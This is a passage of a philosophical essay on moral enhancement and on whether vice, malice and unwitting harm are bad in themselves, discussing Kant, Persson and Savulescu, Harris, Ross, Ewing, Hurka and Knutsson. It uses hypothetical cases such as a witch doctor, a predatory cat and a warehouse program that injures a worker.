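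The lower end of Kant's scale is plausible, since the cat and Psychlops lie there. The upper end depends on his view that people do wrong because they think sluggishly, and that a clear mind finds insight more attractive than the pleasures of the senses. The financier is a counterexample, because she understands exactly what her rival is going through and enjoys it. A defender of Kant could reply that she lacks true wisdom, which includes being moved by other people's suffering. But then it is true by definition that the wise do not sin, and we learn nothing about what an implant that improves memory and foresight would do to its user. Kant also says that the advantages that raise a mind above lower beings allow it to sink far below them, and this describes the financier better.

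### Rare malice among many capable people

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also think that people can become cleverer without becoming better, and they consider this dangerous. Harris (2010) summarises and criticises their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. They claim that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good, and that scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, is making it possible for small groups and even individuals to kill millions. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a large population is bound to include some. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to prevent this is not yet possible. Persson and Savulescu conclude that, until effective moral enhancement is available, faster scientific progress makes things worse in one respect.

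Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the population matters. Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one of them does it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| People able to cause a catastrophe | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
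| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 10% |

If each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, increasing their number from 10,000 to a million raises the overall risk from about 1% to about 63%, although nobody has become worse. Moral enhancement would have to make the average person in this group a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe to bring the risk back to 1%.

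The independence assumption is unrealistic. If the million people belonged to groups of ten that always acted together, and each group had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be only 100,000 independent chances and the risk would be about 10%. But one attack may inspire others, or a war may make many people more willing to attack at once. The figures are invented and leave out defence. If cleverer defenders stopped nine out of ten attacks, the risk from a million people would also fall from 63% to about 10%. This is roughly the hope behind Harris's reply, reported in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, that cognitive enhancement is our best protection against disaster.

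Harris also denies that harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu note that a gunman killed 32 people within minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and claim that it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris answers that anyone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save as many just as fast. In 2009, a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane with 290 people on board. These examples refute the claim about speed, but the danger remains, because Schuringa could save the other passengers only because he happened to be near the attacker, whereas someone with a deadly weapon can choose the time and place. In their reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu maintain that harming is easier, and add that traditional moral education is probably not enough to keep humanity safe.

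On this argument, moral enhancement would need to reach people who want to commit mass murder, but they are unlikely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu accept that it should be compulsory if it is ever safe and effective. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* points out that their worries also include disasters that result from apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The formula is a poor model for these disasters. No single person causes them, so even a voluntary treatment that made most people slightly more considerate could help, though it would do little to stop the few who might release a deadly virus.

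It is also unclear what the treatment would be. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that increasing empathy could make people kinder to their own group but harsher towards outsiders. Harris doubts that any drug could remove only the wrong aversions. Racism, for example, is usually based partly on false beliefs, which education can correct. And someone who felt no strong aversion to a person who had tortured her family would have lost something necessary for morality.

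### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement might take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. He argues that people who could not do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right.

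This is convincing if "must" means being forced to behave well against one's inclinations. But most decent parents could not bring themselves to torture their children, and few people would think them less good or less free than parents who have to resist the temptation. Aristotle ranked people who have no bad desires above those who overcome them. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), Susan Wolf argues that someone can deserve praise for a good act even if she could not have done otherwise, as long as she did it for the right reasons. On this view, a drug that made people care more about one another would not remove their virtue, although giving it to an adult secretly would raise the same worries about manipulation as Beth's case.

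Savulescu and Persson test the objection with a more extreme example in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). They imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them instantly. If someone intends to commit murder or another very serious wrong, the computer changes the intention, and the person believes he has simply changed his mind. It does not intervene to prevent lies or petty cheating, and people who decide for themselves not to kill never trigger it. Savulescu and Persson conclude that everyone is still free to be moral, and that preventing atrocities may justify losing the freedom to commit them.

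The paper argues convincingly that the machine takes no credit away from people who never trigger it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for what he does on his own even if someone was waiting to make him do it had he wavered. In the same way, a woman who spares her brother because she loves him deserves as much credit as she would if the machine did not exist.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything that stopped people from choosing to try to be good could count as moral enhancement. The God Machine does not quite stop them, since a man tempted to kill can still struggle against the temptation before he forms an intention. But if he knows about the machine, he has less reason to struggle, because his victim will be safe either way.

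Suppose he gives in and decides to kill his brother, and the machine erases the decision. He still hates his brother, and tomorrow he may decide to kill him again. He is harmless in this one respect, but he is no better a person than a would-be murderer in a locked cell. A drug that ended his hatred and made him care about his brother would change his character for the better, and if he never again decided to kill him, that would be why. A being that cannot form a bad intention is therefore good if this is because of what it cares about, and only harmless if something else stops it.

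### Would enhanced people be a different kind of moral being?

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhanced people would belong to a higher moral category, like that of Kant's inhabitants of Saturn, even if they became much wiser and kinder than anyone alive today. He argues that the moral status of persons plausibly depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to give reasons and hold one another to account. A brilliant judge is not more of a person than a slow-witted clerk, and Buchanan finds it hard to say what further ability would create a status above that of persons. He later compares biomedical enhancement with literacy and numeracy, which greatly extended what people could think and do without making them a new kind of moral being.

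Buchanan still takes seriously the danger that enhanced people would treat others as inferior, or organise society in ways that others could not cope with. If almost every surgeon took Vincent's drug, hospitals might stop letting anyone with a 30% success rate perform the operation. Those surgeons would lose a job but keep their standing as persons. They would remain fully to blame if they defrauded their patients, even if enhanced people found it much easier to resist the temptation.

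## Are bad acts and traits bad in themselves?

The financier may be fully to blame for ruining her rival even if the only bad things about it are what he and others go through. Whether her cruelty also makes the world worse is a question about value, not blame. Philosophers who think cruelty does this usually compare cases with the same suffering but different conduct or character, such as the storm and the torturer.

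### Two worlds with equal pleasure

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares two states of the universe that contain equal amounts of pleasure. In one, everyone is thoroughly virtuous, and in the other, everyone is highly vicious. Ross thinks the two are plainly not equally good. A hedonist might object that virtuous people would make one another happier, so the amounts could not be equal. Ross answers that much pleasure and pain comes from nature rather than from what people do, so the totals could be equal if the virtuous people had more disease.

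This comparison is hard to imagine accurately. Anyone who pictures a world of vicious people will probably picture their victims, and may forget that just as many people in the virtuous world are ill. Vicious people would presumably also share things less fairly, so some readers may prefer the virtuous world for its fairness.

Ewing (1948), in *Utilitarianism*, describes a similar pair of communities. People in the first are selfish, unjust and stupid, while those in the second are loving, moral, intelligent and artistic, but harsher living conditions make them only about as happy as the first. He thinks the second community is clearly better, but this may be partly because of its art and intelligence.

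In his other, more precise example, two men feel equal pleasure, one from the company of friends and the other from torturing enemies. Ewing thinks the torturer's state of mind is much worse, even apart from its consequences. He adds that this would be true even if nobody suffered, as when a witch doctor roasts images of his foes over a slow fire and wrongly believes he is hurting them. The witch doctor case is the best test of the claim, because there is no victim whose pain could influence our judgement.

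G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that enjoying evil things, as cruel people do, and hating good things are great evils in themselves. He also held that a whole can be better or worse than the sum of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* (2014) mentions that he used this principle to explain desert. Vice and pain are both bad, but Moore thought that punishing a wicked person may make the whole situation better than leaving them unpunished.

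### Acts, attitudes and dormant traits

These examples are mainly about states of mind, so they leave open whether acts are bad in themselves. Ross thought that an act's moral goodness depends only on its motive. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, uses the example of a prosecutor to distinguish whether an act is right from whether its motive is good. If the prosecutor pursues a dangerous criminal out of personal malice, he may do the right thing from a vicious motive. If he has good evidence and wants to protect the public, but the defendant is innocent, he does something wrong without showing any vice. If only attitudes are bad in themselves, the only bad thing in the second case is what happens to the defendant.

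Ewing disagrees. He thinks a lie is bad simply for being a lie, even when someone rightly tells it to prevent something worse. Ross would say instead that there is a duty not to lie, which other duties can outweigh. Ewing suspects that the choice between these views makes little difference, but it does affect how we judge the value of the world. A duty not to lie need not imply that a world with more lies is worse. But if every lie is bad in itself, we have some reason to tell one lie to prevent other people from telling five.

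It is also unclear whether a trait is bad while it is dormant. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that a disposition is only a tendency to act or feel in certain ways, and so has no value apart from those acts and feelings and their effects. Um (2015), in *Virtue, Virtuous Activity, and Moral Self-Indulgence*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he is a virtue ethicist. He imagines Bella, who is fully benevolent but sleeps through her entire life, and concludes that her benevolence has only potential value. Hurka treats momentary attitudes as primary and traits as dispositions to have them. If they are right, a malicious language model that nobody ever runs does not make the world worse just by existing.

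### Loving evil and hating good

Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) contains the most systematic account of why vice is bad in itself. He begins with basic goods, such as pleasure and knowledge, and basic evils, such as pain. He adds that it is good to love what is good and hate what is evil, and evil to love what is evil or hate what is good. *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* (Hiller 2012) gives a simplified version that covers only pleasures and pains.

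| | About something good | About something evil |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good, as when someone enjoys a friend's happiness | Evil, as in malice |
| Pain | Evil, as in envy | Good, as in compassion |

The rules also apply to their own results. Since malice is evil, it is good to feel ashamed of it and evil to enjoy seeing it in others. Hurka's full account covers desires and actions as well as feelings. Some vices are failures of proportion. For example, a selfish man cares much more about his own mild pleasure than about other people's far greater pleasure. Hurka also counts indifference to serious evils as a vice. Without this, the account could not explain what is bad about the aliens, since they take no pleasure in the deaths they cause.

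Hurka thinks that a malicious pleasure is good as a pleasure and evil as malice. The evil usually outweighs the good, but he allows exceptions, such as hearty laughter at someone's mild embarrassment. Many people would prefer to say that there is nothing good about a torturer's enjoyment. Hurka argued that this view is circular. Suppose Alice enjoys her dinner, Ben is pained by her enjoyment, and Clara enjoys Ben's pain. Whether Clara's pleasure is good depends on whether Ben's envy is evil, which depends on whether Alice's pleasure is good. So we seem to need a rule about which pleasures are good before we can state that same rule.

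Hiller avoids the circularity by restricting the basic rule to pleasures that are not about other pleasures or pains. Under that rule, Alice's pleasure is good, so Ben's envy is evil, and Clara's enjoyment of his envy is also evil, with nothing good about it. This seems to work, so someone can hold that malice is bad in itself without accepting that the torturer's pleasure is partly good.

### How bad can an attitude be?

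Ross thought that any amount of virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, objects that a virtuous person in constant agony would then have a better life than a slightly less virtuous person who lived in ecstasy. He holds that an attitude always matters less than its object. Um quotes this principle as covering evil as well as good, so malicious pleasure in someone's pain is always less bad than the pain itself.

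Hurka's main argument for this limit concerns virtue. If the good of compassion could outweigh the badness of the pain, it could be better for someone to suffer and receive compassion than for nobody to suffer, which is absurd. The argument does not apply to malice. If malice were worse than the pain, a world with both would be much worse than a world with neither, which is not absurd.

Hurka also uses the principle to explain what is wrong with moral self-indulgence. In Um's example, someone gives money to a homeless boy mainly to be generous, and so cares more about her own virtue than about the boy. A father makes a similar mistake if he hits his son in anger and is then more upset about being a violent man than about his son's pain. His mistake would be easy to explain if the pain is worse than the anger, which is some reason to accept the limit for vice.

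But the limit has odd results when the pain is slight. If a man spends a whole week gloating over a stranger's stubbed toe, his malice would have to be less bad than the pain of stubbing it. The principle also needs some interpretation to cover the witch doctor. His enemies feel no pain, so if his glee is seriously bad, the limit must depend on how bad the pain he imagines would be.

Um rejects the comparison altogether because he thinks the value of virtuous activity differs in kind from the value of pleasure. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* also defends an Aristotelian view on which virtue has a different sort of value, in some sense a greater one. If vice and pain can't be measured on a common scale, we may still be able to say that vice makes the world worse, but not by how much.

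### A million onlookers

Suppose they do have a common scale. In an example with invented numbers, a victim suffers a pain of −10 and an onlooker takes malicious pleasure in it. His malice, not counting the pleasure itself, has a value of −4, which is within Hurka's limit. Now suppose the onlooker is a conscious artificial agent and a million copies of it watch.

| Onlookers | Victim's pain | Total malice | Sum |
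|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −4 | −14 |
| 3 | −10 | −12 | −22 |
| 1,000,000 | −10 | −4,000,000 | −4,000,010 |

Each onlooker's malice is less bad than the victim's pain, but the limit doesn't apply to the total. With only three onlookers, their combined malice is already worse than the pain.

To test this, imagine two victims in different cities, each with a pain of −10. Nobody is watching one of them, while a million viewers are enjoying a broadcast of the other. Rescuers have time either to save the unwatched victim or to cut the broadcast, after which the viewers would watch something harmless and enjoy it just as much. If malice adds up, the rescuers should cut the broadcast, even if it has only three viewers, which seems clearly wrong.

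Addition in general does not seem to be to blame for this result, though it causes trouble elsewhere too. Hurka points out that if we simply add up the value of lives, an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. But addition seems fine when the rescuers can spare either one person a pain of −10 or a million people a pain of −4 each. Almost everyone would choose the million. So either each onlooker's malice is much less bad than a pain of −4, or malice does not add up the way pain does.

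The total could have a limit of its own. If the first onlooker's malice had a badness of 4, and each further onlooker's counted half as much as the one before, the total would be 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, and would never reach 8. Hurka's principle does not require this, but he allows a state's value to depend on its relation to other states. However, the twentieth onlooker's malice would then count for almost nothing, although it is exactly like the first one's, and a crowd of a million cheering at a torture would be hardly any worse than a crowd of ten.

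Nobody seems to have a good answer to whether the badness of many bad attitudes adds up. If it doesn't, a large number of them doesn't make a large difference, which matters for arguments like Knutsson's that the world is worse than people think because vice is so common.

### Anna's compassion

Knutsson cites a case that Noah Lemos and Fred Feldman discussed in 2007. Anna lives in Nazi Germany and is pained by the suffering of the regime's victims. Knutsson takes from this discussion the view that her pain is bad in itself, but that it would be even worse if she were indifferent to their suffering or enjoyed it.

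Suppose someone is distressed by the suffering of victims she cannot help, and a pill would make her indifferent without changing how she behaves. If suffering is the only thing bad in itself, she ought to take the pill, because she would feel better and nobody would be worse off. Anyone who thinks she should refuse it for reasons other than its effects must think that indifference is bad in itself.

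Hurka observes that people sometimes hide their injuries from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising. This is good evidence that compassionate pain is bad, but it doesn't support taking the pill. A woman who hides her illness from a friend wants him not to know about it, rather than to know and not care.

Hiller suggests that compassionate pain may simply be bad, and may seem good only because it usually accompanies something good, such as wishing someone well. On this view, it would be best if Anna wanted the suffering to end but was not tormented by it. Knutsson thinks it is generally bad not to be pained or bothered by others' misery, though he allows for possible exceptions, such as surgeons. He concludes that people in Anna's position are often badly off even if they care, because caring hurts, and worse off if they don't.

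Hiller's suggestion explains the surgeon case better. A surgeon who stays calm while she operates doesn't seem callous, because she is obviously trying to help. The indifferent Anna seems bad because she does not care what happens to the victims, not because she fails to suffer.

### Is vice bad for the vicious?

Indifference might be bad for Anna herself, not only for the world. The classic defence of this kind of view is Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates argues that it is worse to do wrong than to suffer it. Polus objects that Archelaus seems to be doing very well, even though he became ruler of Macedon by murdering his uncle, cousin and seven-year-old half-brother.

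Socrates gets Polus to admit that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. He then argues that one thing can be more shameful than another only by being more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful. But even if this is right, the argument doesn't show that the harm falls on Archelaus rather than on other people.

Socrates also compares injustice to a disease and punishment to its treatment. He concludes that anyone who wanted to harm an enemy should help him escape punishment. Most people think that escaping punishment is good for the wrongdoer. When a war criminal lives comfortably in exile, they are angry because he is doing so well. A defender of Socrates can reply that the man is doing well in some ways and badly in another, but the anger would be odd if he were one of the most unfortunate people alive.

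Knutsson extends the claim to every being with welfare and quotes a more recent version from Aaron Smuts (2014): "Moral repugnance is sufficient to sap a life of positive worth." Smuts's claim is most convincing when applied to monstrous people. However, a life can lack worth, in the sense that it would have been better if nobody had lived it, and still go well for the person who lived it.

Hedonism implies that cruelty does not worsen the life of a retired torturer who is healthy, contented and loved by his family. Theories that identify welfare with getting what one wants usually imply the same. On these theories, facts a person doesn't know about can make his life worse, as when a man wants his colleagues' respect and they secretly ridicule him. So the torturer's cruelty could make his life worse if he wanted to be decent and wrongly believed that he was. But if he never cared about being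 decent, these theories imply that his cruelty does not make his life worse.

Perfectionist theories, which identify a good life with human excellence, seem more promising. Yet Hurka doubts that they can explain why vice is bad by appealing to rationality, since someone who carries out a complex plan to hurt people may be just as rational as someone who helps them. The financier is an example. A perfectionist can add moral virtue to the list of excellences, but anyone who thinks the retired torturer is doing well will object.

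The best evidence that vice does harm the person who has it may be what we want for people we love. A mother might wish for her son's own sake that he had not become a torturer, however contented he was. But parents also want their children to keep promises that require great sacrifice, without necessarily thinking that this makes the children better off. So it is much less clear that vice harms the person who has it than that it makes the world worse, and the witch doctor example supports only the second claim. Anyone who accepts both claims also risks counting the same harm twice. If cruelty lowers the torturer's welfare by 4, the world is already worse by 4, and subtracting anything more would require a separate argument.

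### The case for counting only welfare

The opposing view is that nothing makes the world better or worse in itself except how well or badly lives go. Its most familiar form is hedonism. Hurka (2009) explains in *Virtue as Loving the Good* that Sidgwick rejected both the claim that virtue is the only thing good in itself and the weaker claim that it is one of several.

J. J. C. Smart, a later utilitarian, asks us to imagine a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and is delighted by the thought. Smart compares this sadist with a being who has the same false beliefs but grieves instead, and concludes that the sadist's universe is better. He thinks we find this repugnant because sadists in our own universe do so much harm.

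This is a strong challenge to what Ewing says about the witch doctor. If the sadist's delight turned into grief, the only being in the universe would be worse off and nobody would be better off.

Smart's explanation of our repugnance is also plausible. People learn early to hate cruelty because it nearly always leads to suffering, and they can't switch this reaction off when a philosopher tells them that nobody gets hurt. Similarly, someone standing on a thick glass floor above a canyon may know it is safe and still feel afraid. Our reactions to Ross's two worlds and Ewing's torturer could both be of this kind, and more examples of the same sort would not help settle whether cruelty is bad in itself.

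Ewing replies that hedonists cannot prove that pleasure is good, so they have to rely on intuition, and consistency requires them to accept other intuitions that are just as respectable. But these intuitions do not seem equally well supported. Someone with a toothache does not seem to need a thought experiment to find out that pain is bad, whereas our only evidence that unnoticed malice is bad is that it seems so when we think about it. The debunking argument therefore gives us a reason to be less confident that vice is bad in itself, but does not show that this is false.

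Hedonism also has serious difficulties. It implies that torture is less bad if the torturer enjoys it. Suppose each onlooker gets a pleasure worth +3 from watching a pain of −10. With four onlookers, the pleasure adds up to +12, so the torture makes the world better. This is harder to accept than the conclusion that malice can outweigh pain, because it could justify torturing someone to entertain a crowd.

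A defender of the welfare-only view could avoid this by denying that malicious pleasures make anyone's life better. But he would have to explain why they don't, and the natural explanation is that there is something bad about enjoying another person's pain. He might instead reject simple addition and hold that no number of small pleasures can make up for an agony. That avoids the worst conclusion, but each onlooker's enjoyment would still count as a small improvement.

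### Counting the same harm twice

Another objection is that counting vice counts the same harm twice. Suppose we count the victim's pain as −10 and then subtract 4 for the torturer's cruelty. The cruelty seems so bad only because the pain is so bad, and we have already counted the pain.

On Hurka's account, the badness of malice depends on the badness of its object, but the two can still be distinct. Similarly, a court may set a vandal's fine according to the damage he did, but the fine is still a cost on top of the repairs. The witch doctor is a clearer example because he causes no pain. If his glee is bad, we cannot have already counted its badness as part of someone's suffering.

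The objection is stronger against the claim that harmful acts are bad in themselves. The act of torturing someone includes the victim's pain, or at least would not be torture without it. If we give the act a value of −14 because it hurts so much, and then subtract another 10 for the pain, we have counted the pain twice. Using Moore's principle, we can avoid this by putting the pain at −10 and assigning −4 to the fact that one person deliberately inflicted it on another. But we then have to say what makes that fact bad apart from the pain and the torturer's attitude.

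Ewing's lies suggest that an act may sometimes be bad apart from its effects and motive. A lie can wrong the person who hears it even if it causes no suffering and the liar means well. The warehouse is a harder case. The worker is in pain and has lost the use of his leg, and the program has no attitude towards him. Beyond these facts, it is difficult to say what about its act could be bad.

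## Can an act be bad in itself if nobody is responsible for it?

If only attitudes are bad in themselves, the warehouse program's act adds nothing bad beyond the worker's injury. Knutsson thinks harmful acts matter as well as malice and indifference. He holds that it is worse for any being with welfare to harm others than not to, even if it does so unintentionally and unknowingly.

Knutsson's view goes against a traditional division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* says that "evil" in the broad sense covers anything bad, even a toothache, and that natural evils are those that do not result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents. By that definition, a mouse's death in a cat's claws is a natural evil, like a death in a hurricane. Knutsson's view puts the cat's act in the same group as the torturer's, though he thinks the cat's act may be less bad.

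Knutsson still lists the paper on his website as work in progress, and there seems to be no published criticism of it. Ajantaival's *Varieties of minimalist moral views* (2023) cites it as a defence of the view that acts can have disvalue of their own. Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* cites it for the idea that virtue is just the absence of vice. Neither Ajantaival nor Vinding assesses the argument, and their citations are not independent support, since Ajantaival thanks Knutsson for comments and Vinding has written with him.

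### Six kinds of act and trait

Knutsson argues that many acts and traits of six kinds have final disvalue.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Harming others | Violence, hurtful speech, pollution, taking scarce resources at others' expense |
| Subjecting others to risks of harm | Driving recklessly without hitting anyone; creating beings who might suffer terribly |
| Enabling suffering to bring about supposed goods | Helping to create a population in which some lives are miserable so that others can be happy |
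| Ignoring harms to bring about supposed goods | Leaving victims of violence without help in order to bring more happy beings into existence |
| Evaluative optimism | Believing that other people's bliss can outweigh someone's extreme misery |
| Not being pained by others' misery | Feeling nothing on hearing that a close relative is in agony in hospital |

He allows exceptions, such as harming an attacker in self-defence or doing harm to prevent something worse.

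He argues for these claims in four ways. He appeals to intuition, and he points to facts that people may overlook, such as how much worse torture could become as technology improves. He also generalises from clear cases to new beings and situations, unless there is a specific reason not to. Finally, he follows the philosopher Michael Slote in arguing that some acts are bad partly because of what they express, such as neglectfulness.

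Knutsson also argues that the last four kinds may belong to the first as well, because optimism or indifference may harm people who are suffering. Someone in great distress may feel alone, or feel that others are trivialising her suffering, if she learns that they are untroubled by it or think the world is good in spite of it. Knutsson says that he has not established that this happens. Even if it does, the argument does not apply to optimists who keep their opinion to themselves.

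The six kinds require different abilities. Only a being with opinions about value can be an evaluative optimist, so a cat cannot be one. Harming others requires only that a being acts. Not being pained by others' misery requires no abilities and is true even of a stone. The extension to animals and simple machines therefore depends mostly on what Knutsson says about harm.

### From monsters to predators

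Knutsson starts with the most monstrous people who have ever lived. If anything people do can make their own lives worse in itself, what these people did surely does. He then turns to more common violence, the kind that leads to a long prison sentence, which also seems clearly bad. Next he considers milder and less direct harms, such as polluting or buying products that involve harm to animals. He sees no convincing reason why these should be different, and asks where anyone would draw the line.

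Knutsson thinks that harming others can be bad in itself even if the one who does it does not know that it is harmful or wrong. He gives the example of a human who lacks empathy, has no sense of right and wrong, or does not realise that wounds hurt. He thinks it is still worse to be such a person and harm others. If a lack of understanding does not exempt a human, it does not exempt an animal either. He finds no other feature that would exempt any being with welfare.

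Animals kill, wound, poison and rape one another. They also harm each other indirectly, for example by eating food that another animal needs to survive. Knutsson considers such acts bad in many cases. He says they may be less bad if the animal has no other way to survive, or if it does not understand that others feel pain and fear, but that they still seem bad.

He claims that it is worse to be a being that harms others than one that does not, whatever the being's nature. He does not say that a predator acts wrongly, should have been different, or is responsible for anything. Nor does he say that it is a defective member of its species, since a cat that kills mice is a normal cat.

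### What made the first case bad?

The monstrous people at the start of the argument wanted their victims to suffer, knew exactly what they were doing, and caused enormous harm. By the time the argument reaches the cat, only the harm is left. If malice and knowledge made the first case bad, the conclusion does not follow, even if each step looks small. Tea that cools one degree at a time eventually becomes cold, although nobody can say at which degree it stopped being hot. Similarly, the difficulty of drawing a line between the cases does not show that the first and last are alike.

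It is better to test the features separately. Ewing's witch doctor has malice but harms nobody, and his glee does seem bad. Similarly, Knutsson (2023) imagines people who always act perfectly but have sadistic desires and would hurt others if they got the chance, and says that they would be morally better without those desires. This is good evidence that attitudes matter apart from acts. To show that harm matters apart from attitudes, we need a case of harm without a bad attitude.

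Suppose a sleepwalker at a campsite steps on a stranger's hand and breaks two of his fingers. A falling branch breaks two of another camper's fingers and causes exactly the same pain. Few people would think that the first injury makes the world worse than the second does. This suggests that malice or knowledge, and not harm alone, made the torturer's act worse than the storm.

Knutsson can reply that he is usually talking about the welfare of the one who does the harm. The question is then whether it is worse to be the sleepwalker than someone who slept quietly all night, and here his view has more intuitive support. The same essay mentions a father who reversed his truck and accidentally killed his own child. Knutsson uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to imagine what others go through, but it also bears on unwitting harm. Even if the father had died of a heart attack a moment later,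 without learning what he had done, many people would think that something had gone terribly wrong in his life.

However, the father loved his child and desperately wanted not to hurt her, and the sleepwalker presumably doesn't want to break people's fingers. Their lives went badly partly because they did something they would have hated to do. The cat has no wish to be harmless, so these cases do not show that killing mice is bad for the cat.

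A woman who hangs a bell on her cat's collar so that it catches fewer mice does it for the sake of the mice. If Knutsson is right, she also benefits the cat, provided that it stays as well fed and entertained as before. People may wish, for the sake of a torturer they love, that the torturer had not tortured anyone, but hardly anyone wishes for a cat's own sake that it had not caught a mouse. Knutsson could say that people overlook this benefit because it is small and they have never thought about it. That is possible, but his argument relies on intuition, and very little intuition supports it in the cat's case.

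People give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful to humans, regardless of how intelligent or sentient the animals are, according to research by Piazza, Landy and Goodwin cited in Delon's article in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy. This may be why "it is worse to be a shark" sounds plausible. But people usually pity those whose lives go badly, and people who fear sharks do not pity them for being sharks.

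If welfare consists of pleasure or getting what one wants, a successful hunt normally makes the cat's life better. Knutsson's claim fits best with an objective list theory, on which some things are good or bad for a being whatever it feels or wants. Ajantaival reports that in a 2020 survey 53% of 967 philosophers leaned towards such theories, compared with 19% for desire theories and 13% for hedonism. Vinding describes a version that lists only bad things, such as ill health, lack of autonomy and vice. But someone can put vice on the list without adding harm, since they can think that vice is bad for a person and easily deny that a cat has any vices.

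### Neglect and the ability to care

Knutsson also argues that harmful acts are bad because of what they express, such as brutality, selfishness, recklessness or a lack of concern. Most of these words seem to presuppose that the being could have cared. A goldfish that ignores a hungry baby's crying is not neglectful in the way that a father who forgets to feed the baby is. If words like "callous" and "neglectful" don't apply to beings that cannot care about others, this argument leaves out many beings with welfare.

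Knutsson's best reply is that some of the items on his list do not presuppose any such ability. He mentions "mindless harming", and a shark may really lack empathy. But a lack is not always a defect. Humans cannot fly, and nobody thinks this makes their lives go badly. People usually explain the difference by what is normal for a species, so that a blind man lacks something he should have and a blind worm does not. Knutsson cannot use this explanation, because he says his claim does not depend on a being's nature or on what is characteristic of its species.

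He could claim more modestly that a shark would be better off with empathy, just as a human might be better off with the ability to fly. This would fit his general preference for calling things "better" or "worse" rather than good or bad. But then lacking empathy is no more a misfortune for a shark than being unable to fly is for a human.

The trait of not being pained by others' misery raises a similar problem. Suppose a two-month-old baby lies contentedly in her cot while a neighbour is in agony. Most people would see nothing bad in her contentment. Knutsson could make an exception for infants, as he tentatively does for surgeons. But the reason to exempt the baby is that she cannot grasp anyone's misery, and he does not think the same inability fully exempts the cat. He might answer that the cat, unlike the baby, hurts someone. But then the harm explains why the cat's act is bad, and the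 cat's lack of concern adds nothing to that explanation.

### Is unwitting help good?

Knutsson credits the philosopher Krister Bykvist with the objection that there are good acts and traits as well as bad ones. This gives us another way to test the generalisation. We could start with the most heroic people who have ever lived, move on to ordinary kindness, indirect benefits and people who help others without knowing it, and end, by the same reasoning, with bees that save a village from famine by pollinating its crops. Hardly anyone thinks that saving the villagers makes the bees' lives go better for the bees. If the argument fails for helpful acts, it probably fails for harmful ones too.

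Knutsson replies that there is an ideal way to act and be, and that falling short of it makes a life worse but reaching it does not make a life good. He compares this with Joseph Kupfer's suggestion that virtue is like health, in that a grateful person is free from ingratitude as a healthy person is free from disease. He adds that even if kindness were good in itself, no amount of it could counterbalance the most monstrous acts.

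This answers the complaint that Knutsson has counted only one side, but not the comparison with the bees. If the ideal includes helping others, bees that happen to live near a village come closer to it than identical bees on an uninhabited island. If it includes only harming nobody, a nurse who harms nobody comes no closer to it than a man who sleeps through his whole life. Knutsson might accept this, since he believes that nothing has positive value and that an empty world would be the best possible. People who reject those beliefs have less reason to accept that harm counts and help does not.

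### The hurricane and the unconscious program

If harm can be bad in itself without malice or knowledge, something else has to explain why a hurricane's effects do not count. Knutsson makes his claim only about beings with welfare, and a hurricane has none. This is a good answer where disvalue for a being is concerned.

The same answer excludes the warehouse program if welfare requires consciousness. Some theories do not require it, and if welfare is simply getting what one wants, the program may have welfare. But its only goal is to move the goods quickly, so on such a theory the injury would be bad for the program only if it caused a delay.

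Disvalue simpliciter is harder to deal with. Knutsson finds it reasonable to say that harmful acts make the world worse in this way, but he does not say separately which beings' acts do so. Suppose he again includes only beings with welfare. Imagine that the conscious warehouse agent feels faintly content while it plans its routes, but that this feeling does not affect anything it does. It makes the same calculation as the unconscious program and causes the same injury. It would be strange if the feeling made the agent's act bad in itself when the program's act is not. Knutsson could say that only a being with welfare has a life, and so only such a being can live in a better or worse way. That may explain why the act is bad for the conscious agent, but not why it makes the world worse in some further way.

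He could instead include everything that acts in pursuit of a goal. This would exclude the hurricane and include the unconscious program. But suppose the program and a collapsing shelf are each about to cause an equally painful injury, and a safety officer has time to prevent only one. The company will scrap both the program and the shelf tomorrow, so no future injuries are at stake. If the program's act is bad in itself, she should prevent the injury it would cause. Yet she seems to have no more reason to prevent that injury than the other.

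Counting what a hurricane does as bad in itself would clearly be double counting, since each death would count once as a death and again as something the hurricane did, although it would avoid having to draw a line. An unconscious program that doesn't understand injuries can therefore do harm, but this probably makes the world no worse than the same injury from a falling shelf would.

### Does badness require responsibility?

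One rival view is that an act is bad in itself only if someone is responsible for it. This view explains why the torturer differs from both the storm and the sleepwalker. In *Freedom and Value*, Haji (2008) argues that free will affects not only blame but also how good a life is for the one who lives it, and whether one possible world is better than another. His argument does not commit him to the rival view, but it makes that view easier to accept.

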